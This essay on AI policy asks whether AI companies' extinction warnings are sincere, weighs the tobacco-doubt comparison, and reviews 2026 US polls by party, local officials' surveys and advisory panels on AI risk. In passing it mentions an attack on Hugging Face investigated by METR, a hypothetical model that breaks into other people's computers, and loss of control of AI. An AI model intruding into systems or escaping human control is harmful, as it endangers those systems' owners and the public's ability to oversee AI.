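Many AI companies' lobbyists have opposed AI rules, which would be surprising if the companies warned of danger mainly to get rules. OpenAI's head signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but in August 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047 and said that Congress should regulate AI instead of the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes how the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, opposed a broad AI bill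 in Connecticut and asked the governor to veto it. The governor signed the bill.

The association also wants federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Its chief economist estimated that this would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on the association's own assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. Like warnings about extinction, this expert forecast has a commercial interest behind it.

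This lobbying is good evidence against the idea that the whole industry is spreading fear to get regulated. It doesn't clear every company, because a company could warn of danger in general, oppose strict state laws, and ask for a weak federal law that overrides them, so that it seems responsible without having to change much. We can therefore infer little about a company's motives from its support for "regulation" unless we know which regulation it supports.

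The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that covers only very large models, would have stopped states from adding their own duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed changing that clause to make the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. A company that wants safety should prefer or at least accept the new version, while one that mainly wants to escape state laws should prefer the original.

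Anthropic's record is mixed, but better than the charge suggests. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It later endorsed SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had backed a rival group that opposes strict state rules. Anthropic also opposes overriding state laws, unlike the trade association.

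Voluntary sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than endorsements because, as Spence's theory of signalling implies, they are harder for an insincere company to make. Anthropic says it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also bars new models that advance the frontier from working on their successors for 14 days. The delay is probably a large sacrifice in such a close race. The 14-day bar is much weaker evidence, since Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days. He also describes all of these measures as experiments that the company could end.

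None of this shows whether Amodei is right about the danger, but METR independently investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so outsiders don't have to take his word for everything.

### Tobacco and climate change

Companies have exploited scientific disagreement before. In January 1954, after experiments had linked tobacco tar to cancer in mice, American cigarette companies questioned the evidence and promised more research in an advertisement published in hundreds of newspapers. A tobacco executive described doubt as the industry's product in a 1969 memo. The American Petroleum Institute took a similar approach to climate change in a 1998 plan to make ordinary citizens more aware of the uncertainties in climate science.

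The tobacco industry's strategy works because new rules seem premature when people think scientists are still arguing, even if those people don't believe smoking is safe. Someone who wants no rules for AI could use the disagreement over whether AI could cause human extinction in the same way. That is a reason to be wary when a company with money at stake says only that "experts disagree".

The comparison fails in two ways, however. First, tobacco and oil companies promoted doubt about findings that had strong evidence behind them. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and non-smokers and counted the deaths. Researchers can't collect that kind of evidence about human extinction. Second, it is accurate to report that AI researchers are divided, whereas journalists who gave climate sceptics equal time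 made a small minority look like half the field. LeCun's doubts about an AI takeover are an ordinary scientific opinion, and it would be unfair to treat them like the doubts of a scientist paid by a tobacco company.

AI companies also behave differently from cigarette companies, which played down the danger of their product. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The tobacco precedent therefore doesn't help us judge whether to believe such a warning.

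The comparison with tobacco companies works better for narrower questions with good evidence. If a company's own tests showed that its model regularly broke into other people's computers, and the company told the public that this was uncertain, it would be doing what the tobacco companies did. Internal documents eventually revealed the gap between what those companies knew and what they said. Similar documents from AI companies could show that they had understated the risks or overstated them.

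### Polls by party

American voters are much less divided over AI rules than their politicians' statements suggest. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. CNA reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and World Journal's *美國民調：多數選民認為川普政府與國會未認真看待AI風險* gives that poll's sample size and more results by party. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers likely voters in Georgia.

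| Poll (2026) | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 5 October, 3,526 registered voters | Support stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | Support limits on building data centres | 69% | 43% |
| Georgia, 7–15 October, 1,000 likely voters | Government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% |
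| Georgia, same poll | Oppose more data centres | 79% | 47% |

The parties differ by about 20 points on regulation, but most people in both want more of it, as Annenberg also found in the summer. The October polls took place after Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown, so his comments evidently hadn't turned most Republican voters against regulation. A third of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said his administration wasn't taking the risks seriously enough.

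Republican politicians are divided too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wrote a bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill failed in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary election with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI clearly didn't keep him from winning, but one local election doesn't show what Republicans think about the issue.

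It is less clear whether either party benefits from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published the same month, reports a significant advantage for the Democrats. Rasmussen polled voters while AP-NORC polled all adults, and many people will probably pick a party if a pollster doesn't offer "neither" as an option.

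Politicians can use these polls as selectively as they use experts. Someone who supports "stricter regulation" might want Amodei's waiting period, Casar's ban or just a law against fake videos, so supporters of each proposal can claim that voters agree with them. The polls also don't show that the events of 2026 made people more afraid of losing control of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025.

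### What local officials think

A survey suggests that elected officials, too, disagree more about policy than about what AI will do. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

| AI should be regulated by the government | 2022 | 2023 |
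|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Support rose in both parties, and the gap between them halved from 32 points to 16. The share of officials who expected AI to have a negative overall effect by 2100 also rose, from 35% to 55%. ChatGPT is an obvious explanation, although other events between the surveys could have contributed.

Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more willing to regulate. If that is typical of politicians, giving both parties the same expert forecast won't make them agree on what to do. A Republican official may accept that AI will spread misinformation and still think government shouldn't police it.

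In 2023, only 30% of the local officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. They would presumably rely heavily on whoever summarised the evidence for them. Most, however, thought they were unlikely to make such decisions in the next few years. Members of Congress have more staff, meet more lobbyists and have by now heard much more about AI.

### How advisory panels handle disagreement

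Advisory panels try to give such officials a fair summary. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations (UN) environment and weather agencies set up in 1988, is the usual model. Two bodies now do similar work for AI.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau that governments elect selects them | The chair assembles the writers; more than 30 countries and several international bodies nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
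| Governments' power over the text | They approve the main summary line by line | Their nominees comment, but the writers decide | Members serve in a personal capacity |
| Expressing uncertainty | Fixed terms for confidence and probability | Mostly descriptions in words | No fixed scale in its founding resolution |

The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Its authors also rate their confidence in a finding by how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. These terms work well when they are based on measurements and tested models. Using them for the risk of extinction from AI would make a guess look like a measurement.

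Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, so they find it hard to disown afterwards. In 2021 they all accepted that humans have unequivocally warmed the climate. But the process is slow, and any government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. The *International AI Safety Report* avoids these delays, which suits a subject that changes within months, but governments can ignore the report more easily.

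The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes a range of expert views on loss of control. Some experts consider it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report therefore does not simply repeat the opinion of its chair, Bengio, who is one of the best-known people warning about extinction. A sceptic could still reasonably worry about his role and about the report's scope, which covers risks and leaves most of the benefits aside.

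The UN panel has a more deliberately varied membership. The 2025 resolution that created it calls for a balance of regions and sexes, allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest. It does not call for a balance of opinions about AI risk, so a panel of people from 40 countries could still consist entirely of sceptics, or of people who expect a catastrophe. The panel is independent of governments, but its appointment was still political. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

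### Does a range help anyone decide?

When a report gives only the extremes of expert opinion, each side can pick the one that suits it. A senator who wants strict rules can accurately quote the 2025 description of loss of control as saying that some experts think it likely, and her opponent can just as accurately quote it as saying that others think it implausible. Each side can still be selective when a report gives the full distribution. About half of the respondents in the 2024 AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, so a campaigner could truthfully cite that half and a lobbyist the other.

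Publishing only the median would be worse than publishing the range, because a panel that did so would hide the experts who think the danger is enormous and those who think it is imaginary, and politicians would soon find them anyway. A panel helps more by reporting how many experts hold each view and why, because officials can then ask whether those reasons apply to the decision they face.

It also helps to work out which differences would change the decision. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and removes one-thousandth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. If the risk is 10%, the rule prevents $10 billion of expected damage. If the risk is 0.1%, it prevents only $100 million. The rule breaks even at a risk of 1%, so disagreement over whether the risk is 5% or 20% doesn't affect whether the rule is worth having.

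The superforecasters who put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1% would still oppose this rule because of its cost, and an official would have to decide how much weight to give them. She would also need to ask whether the rule removes one-thousandth of the risk, and experts on regulation may be better able to judge that than experts on AI.
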